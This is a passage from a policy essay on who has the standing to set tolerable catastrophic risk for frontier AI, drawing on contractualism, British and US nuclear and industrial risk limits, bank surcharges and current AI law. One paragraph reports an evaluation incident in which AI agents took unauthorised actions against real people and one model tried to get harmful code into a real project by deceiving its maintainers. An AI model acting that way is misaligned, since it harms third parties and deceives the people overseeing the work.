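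A strong argument nevertheless supports the *ex ante* view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. A parent thinking only of her own child could well choose the riskier vaccine. Because every parent has the same reason to choose it, a government that did so could tell each of them that it had acted in their child's interest. According to Rüger, even Scanlon changed his position and credited Frick's work.

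Rüger finds the argument seductive but rejects it because it can make saving someone depend on knowing who they are. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong ones and leave those hostages permanently but mildly disfigured. If everyone can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one, and on Rüger's figures each has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at that box. On the *ex ante* view, we would therefore let one person die because nobody can see who it is.

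A developer could benefit from the same kind of ignorance. If a study showed that most victims of an AI-enabled epidemic would live in one region, the people there would have a much stronger objection than the average person. Without the study, each of eight billion people would have only a tiny objection. Frick could reply that his argument excuses ignorance only where finding out would be unreasonably expensive, so a rich company would have to pay for such a study.

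The *ex post* view is less strict about AI than it first appears, because Endörfer applies it in full only when at least one person is nearly certain to suffer the harm. Falling debris meets that condition, but a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster does not, even though it also has about ten victims on average. Contractualists assess general principles, however, and a principle that allowed every developer to take the same risk would lead to the 45 per cent chance of disaster calculated above, or to near certainty if the risk were 1 in 100 per release. At those levels, the eventual victims' objection becomes hard to dismiss.

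Even then, saving lives can justify causing some deaths. Most people let ambulances break traffic rules, although an ambulance will occasionally kill someone, because more people would die if ambulances had to wait at red lights. The *ex post* view could permit a frontier release on the same grounds, if the evidence that it would save more lives than it took were good enough. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* takes a middle position, which counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

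Neither side of the dispute supports banning every risky release or treats payment as a full substitute for asking the people at risk. Endörfer gives the example of a man who shoots at strangers' legs with a partly loaded gun and pays anyone he hits. Even full payment would not make this acceptable, and Endörfer quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's warning against treating compensation as "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others".

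### Why good results are not enough

People with the same facts would agree to different things. This weakens the reasonable argument that if a release would leave everyone better off, people would have agreed to it anyway, so perhaps nobody needs to ask them.

The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought they would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible, while Harsanyi thought they would choose rules that give the highest average welfare. A follower of Rawls might therefore refuse almost any chance of human extinction, but a follower of Harsanyi might accept a small chance in exchange for large enough benefits.

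People could disagree about which risk to take even if they knew the exact probabilities. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can send in a repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one person. Experts cannot calculate an answer that is right for everybody, so someone has to make the choice.

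The reason to involve the people at risk is that they have to live with the choice. Warren (2017) writes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect them are likely to be subject to forces they have little or no control over. A say requires accountability, though not necessarily a referendum on each model. The people affected, or someone acting for them, must be able to demand reasons, obtain the facts and impose consequences on whoever decides.

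Developers might answer that such a procedure already exists, because elected legislatures could restrict frontier AI whenever they liked and have allowed it by leaving it largely alone. Legislators in the United States are certainly aware of the subject. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures in February 2026. He thinks some rules are necessary, because without them companies can act in their own interest, but he also warns that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. For that reason, a legislature might reasonably wait before regulating.

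The lack of a prohibition makes a release lawful, but it does not show that voters have accepted the risk. If a legislature had debated a limit on catastrophic risk and voted it down, developers could fairly cite that decision. Inaction is weaker evidence of approval, because it can also result from deadlock, lobbying or inattention. VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, accuses the White House, Congress and the leading companies of making "no serious effort to control" AI. The government has since sought voluntary promises from developers, but Brookings' *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* objects that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Officials who know of the danger and do nothing share responsibility with the companies.

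### What a company can supply

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. Ignoring these people would lead to worse decisions.

Developers' knowledge helps them estimate how likely a disaster is, but it helps much less in deciding how much risk is acceptable. A surgeon usually knows the risks of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have it. Developers' greater knowledge also makes it harder to hold them to account. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* reports a complaint from a panel discussion about the review of an incident involving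 OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. According to the complaint, the outside auditors were unpaid and lacked access to files, so they left basic questions unanswered.

Some companies have tried to build accountability into their own structure. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. This lets directors turn down profitable risks. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders, and not outsiders exposed to the company's risks, can sue directors who fail to strike the balance.

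Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further. Its trustees can elect and remove members of the company's board, which is a real check on the executives. But outsiders can neither appoint nor remove the trustees. They also have no equivalent of the lawsuit that someone can bring on a child's behalf when a trustee mismanages the child's inheritance.

A company could, for example, give representatives of the public a veto over its risk appetite, along with the access and staff to use it well. The decision would then no longer be purely internal. So the last premise is true of today's frontier developers, but not of every possible company.

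### Governments and the people they do not represent

The same argument can count against letting a government decide instead. If victims of the imagined disaster were spread evenly over the world's population, about 9,600 of the 10,000 deaths would occur outside the United States. A US regulator that approved the release would be answerable to about 4 per cent of the people it put at risk.

The *all-affected principle* is that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Modern democracy gives votes mainly to the citizens of a territory, and Fung and Gray observe that others may have a great deal at stake but no democratic way to protect themselves.

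Giving a say only to people who must obey a law may not avoid this, because laws can bind foreigners too, as Goodin (2007) points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that this narrower rule has serious difficulties of its own and needs the all-affected principle to supplement it. On Goodin's expansive reading, the all-affected principle covers anyone a decision might possibly affect. That seems absurdly broad for most decisions, but it comes close to literally describing who is at risk from a technology that could start a pandemic.

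The people who have not agreed to the risk also include those who do not exist yet. After a catastrophe, they would inherit a ruined world or never be born, and no electoral reform can give them a vote. Someone can speak for them, but they cannot dismiss a representative who does it badly.

Governments have bad incentives as well as limited standing. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will accept too much risk for everyone else, just as a firm does when it counts only its own losses. It may also fear that a rival country will overtake it and gain a military or economic advantage. Tech Policy Press doubts that a federal review by intelligence officials, under the direct influence of large technology companies, would be better than leaving the decision to executives.

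This is too pessimistic as a general view of governments. Standing comes in degrees, and a regulator that is partly accountable to the public has more of it than a developer that is barely accountable to the public at all. A US regulator answers imperfectly to 340 million people, far more people than a company has shareholders, and voters can replace the politicians who oversee it. The regulator can also order a developer to hand over evidence.

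A government also needs less authority over foreigners to forbid a dangerous release than to permit one. If Britain stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, people in Kenya may lose some benefits, but if Britain approves the release, it helps put their lives in danger. National regulators can therefore set strict limits without waiting for other countries, but one country's approval does not settle whether people elsewhere may be exposed to the risk.

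Giving every country a veto would bring back Hansson's stalemate, since some government would object to almost anything. This suggests an international body with the narrow job of setting a common ceiling on the risk of catastrophes that cross borders. Countries could set lower limits at home and would keep control over local harms. Governments that feared losing an AI race would also accept a ceiling more easily if it bound their rivals.

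Such a body would have to decide how to weight votes. One vote per country would give a state of 10,000 people as much weight as India. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. For a risk of human extinction, where almost everyone's life is at stake, each person's vote would have roughly equal weight. For a danger concentrated in one region, the votes of people there would count for more. Angell and Huseby also discuss giving everyone the same total voting power and letting each person divide it among decisions, so that those who cared most about AI could use more of it on AI decisions.

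Governments have not agreed to anything close to these schemes, and many governments do not answer to their own people. Even so, an international ceiling would have a better claim to be a societal risk tolerance than one set for the world by a single country or company.

### Deciding alone and deciding at all

The argument so far allows developers to make some decisions about risk. A bank's board chooses the bank's risk appetite within capital requirements that the board did not set. A developer could similarly choose its own level of risk below a publicly set limit, decide how to meet it, and release low-risk products without asking anyone. It could also refuse to release a model that a regulator would allow. Refusing may deprive outsiders of benefits, but it doesn't put them in danger without their consent.

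Making developers seek public approval for every model would be a much stronger demand, and it could reduce safety. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that people can learn what good AI safety looks like only through real-world experience, as they did with cybersecurity. This supports allowing limited releases with careful monitoring, but it gives little reason to let the company choose how large an experiment to run on people who have not volunteered.

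Public limits on risk barely exist for frontier AI. Even without them, the five premises, taken strictly, imply that a developer should not impose a serious risk until an accountable procedure has approved it, even if rivals go ahead. A developer could object that holding back would leave the field to more careless companies, and it might be right. It could then claim to be acting in an emergency, but it would still owe outsiders its best estimate of the risk, access for independent examiners, and a commitment to obey a public limit once one existed. Those steps would make its decision easier to defend, but they would not give it the authority to impose the risk.

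### Three hard cases

A developer's decision to train a model and keep it for its own research looks like a private matter, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they do not have. Tech Policy Press notes that people saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Mythos over cybersecurity risks as an attempt to be responsible.

But thieves might steal such a model, or it might act outside the company's computers in ways nobody intended. It might also help build a more dangerous successor. If any of these risks is serious, the developer's claim to decide alone is weaker than it would be for a public release, because outsiders get fewer benefits in exchange for the risk and independent researchers have less chance to discover a problem. A public limit should therefore cover the training and internal use of the most capable models as well as their release. Ordinary internal use of a weaker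 model would not need outside approval.

A release can lower total risk while raising it for some people. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 2 per cent chance per year of a cyberattack that shuts it down, or 20 shutdowns a year on average. A new model can find flaws in hospital software. After its release, 900 hospitals use it to repair their systems, and their risk falls to 0.5 per cent. The other 100 can't afford the repairs, and attackers use the model against them, which raises their risk to 6 per cent. The average falls to 10.5 shutdowns a year (4.5 + 6), but patients at the 100 poorer hospitals now face three times the risk of a shutdown.

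The release does more good than harm, but those patients have a fair complaint, especially if somebody could have helped their hospitals first. Each month of delay would also lead to about 0.8 extra shutdowns (9.5 ÷ 12), so a developer could not reasonably wait years for an international vote.

A regulator could write rules in advance that let developers quickly release products that strengthen defences, much as public authorities exempt ambulance drivers so that they can decide on the spot whether to go through a red light. The developer would have to supply evidence, give vulnerable organisations early access and submit to a review afterwards. Without such conditions, developers would be tempted to describe their next product as defensive.

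During a routine evaluation of hacking ability in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave seven models a challenge in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceive the people in charge of it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

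A public body had helped to create this risk. To measure the models' full ability, it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had no system designed to watch the test as it ran. The institute had judged this trade-off acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), acknowledged that the people targeted had no part in the evaluation.

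The institute behaved accountably once it discovered the problem. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, contacted those affected, published what had happened and arranged to work with METR on an independent review. British voters can also hold ministers responsible for it. But the institute took these steps after the exposure, and the British parliament doesn't answer to a software developer who lives abroad.

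Seeking consent from everyone on the internet would have been absurd, and the test was meant to protect the public. But the institute could probably have learned much the same with less danger to others, since it already used finer controls on network access in all its other evaluations. Endörfer cites a principle from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai that applies here: people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at a lower risk. The institute now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and a developer running the same test in private would have owed outsiders at least as much care.

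## How public bodies set tolerable risk, and whether this works for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers face few public limits on risk, but regulators have set such limits for other dangerous activities for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk from a chemical site intolerable if the chance of an accident there killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Limits like this are attempts to state how much risk society will tolerate, and they stay the same whether or not an accident would bankrupt the firm.

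### How Britain chose its numbers

Britain's limits grew out of a dispute over nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and wrote that public opinion should underlie them. HSE published a first version in 1988, invited comments and published those too. A second inquiry, into a reactor planned for Hinkley Point, examined the document closely, and HSE published a revised version in 1992.

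In that revision, HSE started from the highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE made 1 in 1,000 the limit for workers and reasoned that the limit for a member of the public should be at least ten times lower. This gave 1 in 10,000, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE kept its general limit but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which it thought could broadly meet that standard. It also set a lower boundary of 1 in a million, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, and considers risks below that broadly acceptable.

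A risk between the two boundaries is tolerable only if the firm has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The firm must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In practice, this duty matters more than the upper limits, which HSE wrote in 2001 "rarely bite". Construction workers' risk of death, for example, was then about 1 in 21,000 a year. Firms are also expected to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates show. Frontier AI has much less established practice, so regulators would have to rely more on a numerical limit.

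HSE infers what people will tolerate from what they already put up with, but a miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby. The tenfold step from workers to the public is also a judgement rather than a measurement. But anyone can see how HSE reached its figures, and an independent inquiry persuaded it to use a stricter one. HSE describes the figures as guidelines to apply with common sense, although Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain about how people use such targets in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

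### Limits for large disasters

A limit on each person's risk can miss a disaster that spreads a small risk over many people. The imagined AI release, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, would easily pass HSE's test for individuals.

HSE based its limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people on its survey of Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial sites on the Thames. It calculated that safety improvements there had cut the chance of a major accident to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the survey reports, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and that level of risk then became a standard for other places.

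Regulators extend such a standard to other sizes of accident with an *FN curve*, a graph of the expected frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a similar idea for reactors in 1967, but measured accidents by the radioactive iodine they released. A British committee on the transport of dangerous substances drew its limit so that an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be ten times less likely. A regulator especially worried about large disasters could require such an accident to be a hundred times less likely.

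The table extends HSE's limit in both ways. Its figures for more than 50 deaths are illustrative, because HSE warns that its limit applies directly only to major industrial sites.

| Deaths in one event, at least | Highest tolerable chance per year | With extra caution about large disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 million |
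| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

In the middle column, the imagined release is a thousand times over the limit, even though it passes the test for individuals. The method stops being useful in the bottom row, because nobody could tell a 1 in 2 trillion risk from one a thousand times higher.

The starting point is also inexact. In 1992 HSE linked the Canvey figure of 1 in 5,000 to an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, while an appendix gave the same figure for 500 deaths. By 2001 HSE applied it to 50 deaths. If the line started at 500 deaths, the limit for 10,000 deaths would be 1 in 100,000. The risk from the imagined release would still be 100 times that limit, so a rough limit can be enough to decide a clear case.

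Countries have set very different limits on the risk of accidents that kill 1,000 people, according to a survey cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The Swiss environment office set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Much of this difference must come from how officials set the limits and what they apply them to, because the Swiss and the British don't differ that much in how they value life.

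### The American nuclear goals

The US Congress told nuclear regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left them to decide what that meant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes how the agency arrived at numerical safety goals. No method for calculating the overall risk of a typical US reactor existed until 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals and proposed a trial set the following year.

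The committee compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. Industry groups also made proposals. The NRC held two workshops that included public interest groups and academics. It published a draft policy for comment in 1982, started a two-year trial in 1983 and adopted the final goals in 1986.

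The NRC's 1986 policy set a goal that the average person near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no higher than 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents. For example, if that other risk were 1 in 2,000 a year, the limit would be 1 in 2 million. A similar goal limited the surrounding population's risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1 per cent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Many people in the industry thought 1 per cent was more appropriate. The policy was not a binding regulation, but it influenced how NRC staff decided whether existing plants needed improvements.

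Two features of these goals make them hard to copy for AI. The comparison with coal worked because coal and nuclear plants produce the same electricity, whereas no older technology does everything a frontier model does. The NRC also left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, which it intended to keep very low by other means. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier AI, so an AI regulator could not leave it out and still claim to have limited the total risk.

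### A bank rule based on harm to others

Most bank rules deal with external harm only indirectly. An exception is the extra capital that the US Federal Reserve requires from the largest banks, which it calls global systemically important banks, or GSIBs. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* defines a bank's *expected impact* as the harm its failure would do to the financial system multiplied by the probability that it will fail. The surcharge is supposed to bring this down to the expected impact of a large bank that is not systemically important:

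probability of failure × harm = reference bank's probability of failure × reference bank's harm

Suppose the reference bank has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year and its failure would do 100 billion dollars of harm. Its expected impact is 1 billion dollars. If a bigger bank's failure would do 400 billion dollars of harm, its chance of failing must be 1 in 400 to keep the expected impact the same. The bigger bank has to hold enough extra capital to achieve that.

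Under the 2015 rule, each of these banks calculates its surcharge by two methods and must meet the higher one (Federal Reserve, 2015). The second method generally gives the higher result and takes account of how much the bank relies on short-term market borrowing, the kind of funding that disappeared in 2008.

With this formula, the Federal Reserve could avoid saying how much harm to the economy is tolerable. It had to decide only that the biggest banks should not impose more expected harm than a smaller reference bank does. If the reference bank is too risky, the big banks may be too. The Federal Reserve also acknowledged that no single way to set the surcharge was widely accepted, and it considered several before choosing this one.

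The Financial Services Forum (2025), an industry group, has used the same formula to argue for weaker requirements. It points to a separate rule that requires the largest banks to have enough capital and long-term debt to absorb their losses if they fail. It assumes that this rule cuts a big bank's chance of failure by 30 per cent and the cost of the failure by 10 per cent, so the expected cost falls to 63 per cent of its former level (0.7 × 0.9). The group argues that regulators should lower the bank's capital requirement until the expected cost rises to match the reference bank's again. ALARP prevents this, because a firm whose risk is already below the limit must still take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

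An AI regulator could borrow the formula's basic idea and require a developer whose model could do four times the harm to make disaster a quarter as likely. But banking regulators have long records of losses and failures, and can use smaller banks as a reference. No AI developer could serve as that reference, because none has a chance of causing a catastrophe that is both known and publicly accepted.

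### Proposals for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 that regulators should ideally set risk thresholds for AI because they are the most legitimate bodies to do it. Campos and colleagues agree, and for harms that are hard to quantify they suggest describing the disaster in words and attaching a probability. In their example, the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure should be no more than 10 per cent a year. That is 500 times HSE's 1 in 5,000, though the two are not directly comparable because damage to infrastructure may not kill anyone. A limit that doesn't specify how bad the damage must be could cover anything from a brief power cut to a national emergency.

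Before choosing a number, a regulator would also have to decide what period, area and causes of harm the number would cover. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit companies' yearly planning but might miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The NRC could limit its goals to people within 1 mile or 50 miles of a plant, but harm from AI could occur anywhere. The regulator might count attacks carried out with a model but exclude harm to workers whose jobs the model replaces.

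A regulator could base its numerical limit on the risks people already take, other industries' limits, or a comparison of costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied existing limits, but think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because its benefits could be unlike any other industry's. Shipping regulators did a similar analysis by working out how much benefit justifies one expected death, but they estimated benefits from companies' revenue. For AI, revenue would understate the value of a scientific discovery that anyone can use for free. It could also make a developer appear to deserve a looser limit just because it had raised its prices.

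Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, mostly avoid probabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the Berkeley researchers would set the threshold at a model that is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. For instance, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) will be public might be limited to half the ability of a human expert, because its developer could not withdraw it later. They also include slower harms such as widespread discrimination, which a limit on deaths in a single event would miss.

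They object to leaving these limits to industry because damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair, for example, might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They also report a 2024 survey of AI experts by Uuk and colleagues, in which 51 to 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crossed one. The survey is useful evidence about feasibility, but it doesn't settle who should set the thresholds, since "third parties" could mean regulators, auditors or standards bodies.

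Polling the public would not settle the matter either, because the answers could depend heavily on whether the poll described the imagined release by its possible death toll or by the tiny extra risk to each person. HSE published its reasoning, invited objections and defended its figures at a public inquiry. This was slower than a poll, but it gave people time to notice that both descriptions were true.

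### Dividing a limit among developers

Suppose a regulator decides that the whole AI industry may create no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills 50 or more people. This applies HSE's figure for a single industrial site to an entire industry. If the regulator divides that chance equally among five developers, each may create a chance of 1 in 25,000 per year. A developer that releases five models a year would have to keep the average to no more than 1 in 125,000 per model.

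Equal shares would be easy to exploit, because a company could split in two and claim two shares. They would also shrink whenever a competitor entered the market. With a sixth developer, each share would fall to 1 in 30,000, and a company could breach its limit without changing anything.

The regulator could instead divide the limit among companies in proportion to how much people use their models. British officials tried something similar with dangerous cargo. They multiplied the risk per tonne at Canvey Island by the tonnage handled elsewhere to find places that needed closer study. The table shows the limit divided among five developers, using made-up shares of total use.

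| Developer | Share of use | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 in 12,500 |
| B | 30% | 1 in 16,667 |
| C | 15% | 1 in 33,333 |
| D | 10% | 1 in 50,000 |
| E | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |

This gives developers A and B room to serve more people, and perhaps do more good. But it rewards growth and favours established companies. The number of users is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, because a model with few users can still be extremely dangerous if one of them is a capable terrorist.

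Both methods assume the regulator can separate one developer's risk from another's. But attackers can switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so minimum safeguards for every developer might work better than individual shares.

Nuclear regulators also struggled to limit total risk. In 1988 HSE concluded that one considerable accident every 10,000 years would be just tolerable from a whole programme of modern reactors. With 20 reactors, this would allow each a 1 in 200,000 chance of such an accident per year. By 1992 HSE had largely given up on dividing a national limit among reactors. It still thought there must be some maximum tolerable number of reactors, but found it difficult or impossible to specify one because competing companies would propose reactors one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. HSE decided to keep the total risk in mind but apply the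 limit to each plant.

AI has the same difficulties, and new models appear much faster than new reactors. Foreign developers add another difficulty. HSE could not include French reactors in its calculations, though an accident at some of them could have affected southern England. If the regulator had no authority over one of the five AI developers, it could stay within its total only by giving the other four less than their equal shares, and even that might not be enough.

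### When estimates differ a thousandfold

A limit is useful only if the regulator can tell whether a developer is within it. Suppose experts' estimates of one developer's risk run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 a year, and the developer's equal share of the limit is 1 in 25,000. The highest estimate is 250 times that share and the lowest is a quarter of it, so the regulator cannot tell from the estimates whether to allow the release. Dividing the limit differently would not help, because even the limit for the whole industry, 1 in 5,000, falls within the range of estimates.

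Experts could reach such a wide range without making any large mistake. Koessler and colleagues describe splitting a biological attack into five stages, from the idea to the release, and asking separate assessors about each. Suppose the best overall estimate is 1 in 3,200, and each stage's estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Five such errors in the same direction would multiply to a factor of 32, so the true risk could be as high as 1 in 100 or as low as about 1 in 100,000. Errors often partly cancel out, but one mistaken assumption, such as misjudging attackers' skill, could push the estimates for every stage in the same direction.

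The regulator could apply its limit to a weighted average of the estimates, as the NRC's advisers proposed for their own limits, but the decision would be controversial. If the regulator gave the highest and lowest estimates equal weight, the average would be about 1 in 200, and the developer would fail. The developer would pass only if the regulator put less than a 0.3 per cent chance on the highest estimate being right. For AI, the most worried expert's estimate would therefore decide nearly every case, unless the regulator had good grounds to dismiss it almost entirely.

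Nuclear estimates have also varied, though apparently by less. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, pointed to two Tennessee plants with the same reactor design and operator. The operator originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at one plant than at the other. After some recalculation, the difference fell to a factor of two. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability and use those figures in an estimate for the whole plant. AI developers can measure how often testers get past a safeguard, but they have no comparable data on real attackers.

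A developer cannot fill this gap with its safety record. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its yearly chance of disaster was below 1 in 25,000, it would need about 75,000 disaster-free years, and its models would have to stay equally safe throughout.

### What a regulator could do with uncertain estimates

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, risk thresholds only inform decisions. Crossing one might then require the developer to run more tests, or to notify a regulator that could veto the release. They also recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. The NRC similarly added a guideline to its 1982 draft that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. It did so because the consequences of an accident were even harder to estimate than its likelihood. An AI regulator could set similar limits on events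 that come before a disaster, such as someone stealing a model or getting past its safeguards.

Using a threshold only to inform decisions makes sense while estimates are so poor, but somebody must still make the final judgement. The NRC's staff, who were to treat the calculations as one factor among others, worked for a regulator. A developer that uses its own threshold this way can explain away any inconvenient estimate, so the threshold restrains it very little. A flexible limit is therefore much more useful when a public body decides how to apply it.

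Another option, which Raman and colleagues favor, is to require developers to show that their models are safe before they go ahead, so that regulators do not have to prove danger. They suggest that developers might compare the upper end of an estimate's uncertainty range with the threshold. In the example, the upper end is 1 in 100, so the model would fail until the developer produced better evidence. This gives the developer, which has the most information and money, a reason to reduce the uncertainty.

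It also gives that party a reason to produce low numbers. If a company's assessors estimated each of the five stages of an attack at half its true probability, the final figure would be 32 times too low, and no single estimate would look absurd. Koessler and colleagues suggest using separate assessors, which would make this harder to do on purpose, especially if the regulator chose them. They also think the regulator may need to make its own estimates.

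In 1992, HSE also refused to accept claims that safety-critical software failed less often than about once in 10,000 uses, because nobody could test every combination of inputs. A reactor that needed to be safer than that had to have a simpler backup system that did not rely on software. An AI regulator could similarly limit how reliable it assumes any one safeguard to be. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts would together fail once in 10,000 only if their failures were unrelated. If the same trick defeated both, the second would add almost no protection.

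The main objection to this burden of proof is that it could block every frontier model, including some with large benefits and a true risk of 1 in 100,000. A regulator could reduce this serious drawback by asking for less proof when a release is small and reversible, such as access for a few hundred monitored users, and much more before a developer publishes a model's weights. Raman and colleagues also expect their approach to encourage releases in stages.

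A regulator could instead avoid probabilities and set limits in words. Britain has banned a few substances outright, including 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer that is very difficult to contain. HSE describes such bans as cases in which nobody could find a control they felt confident would work in practice. A similar rule for AI might forbid the release of any model that could give a novice working instructions for a pandemic weapon until independent testers had failed to get past its safeguards. The regulator could enforce this rule without knowing how many novices wanted such a weapon.

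But limits stated in words are uncertain too. Raman and colleagues define a "substantial" increase in risk as one that is more than detectable, which leaves a lot of room for argument. A rule in words also depends on an unstated judgement about probability, since whoever writes it must think some dangers are likely enough to be worth forbidding. It is better to publish that judgement, even as a rough range, so that people can dispute it.

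Regulators can revise a limit as they learn more. The NRC tested its goals for two years before adopting them, and HSE revised its document on nuclear power after four years. An AI regulator would probably have to move faster, because a developer might release several generations of models in two years. It would also need to make sure that its revisions don't always loosen the limit. Better evidence that a safeguard works can justify letting a developer count it, but the regulator should not raise the limit just because nobody can meet it yet. In the European Union, a code of practice asks developers to write the criteria for acceptable risk that they themselves have to meet.

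## What current AI law leaves to developers

Most laws on frontier AI require a developer to write down what risk it considers acceptable and keep to what it wrote. Few let an official tell the developer that it has accepted too much risk. The table shows who held each power in December 2026.

| Regime | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Who reviews the decision | Who can reject it | Who can stop a model |
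|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office | The European Commission, but only in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | State officials, for compliance, and anyone who reads the published framework | Only the developer | Only the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Only the developer | Only the developer |
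| US order of June 2026 | The developer | Federal reviewers, if the developer takes part | Only the developer | Only the developer |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | The developer | The developer's staff and board, and an auditor it hires | Only the developer | Only the developer |

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but the Act does not specify how much risk may remain. They can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which covers acceptable risk in Measure 4.1.

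Under Measure 4.1, a developer sorts each risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The developer describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must justify this method and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable.

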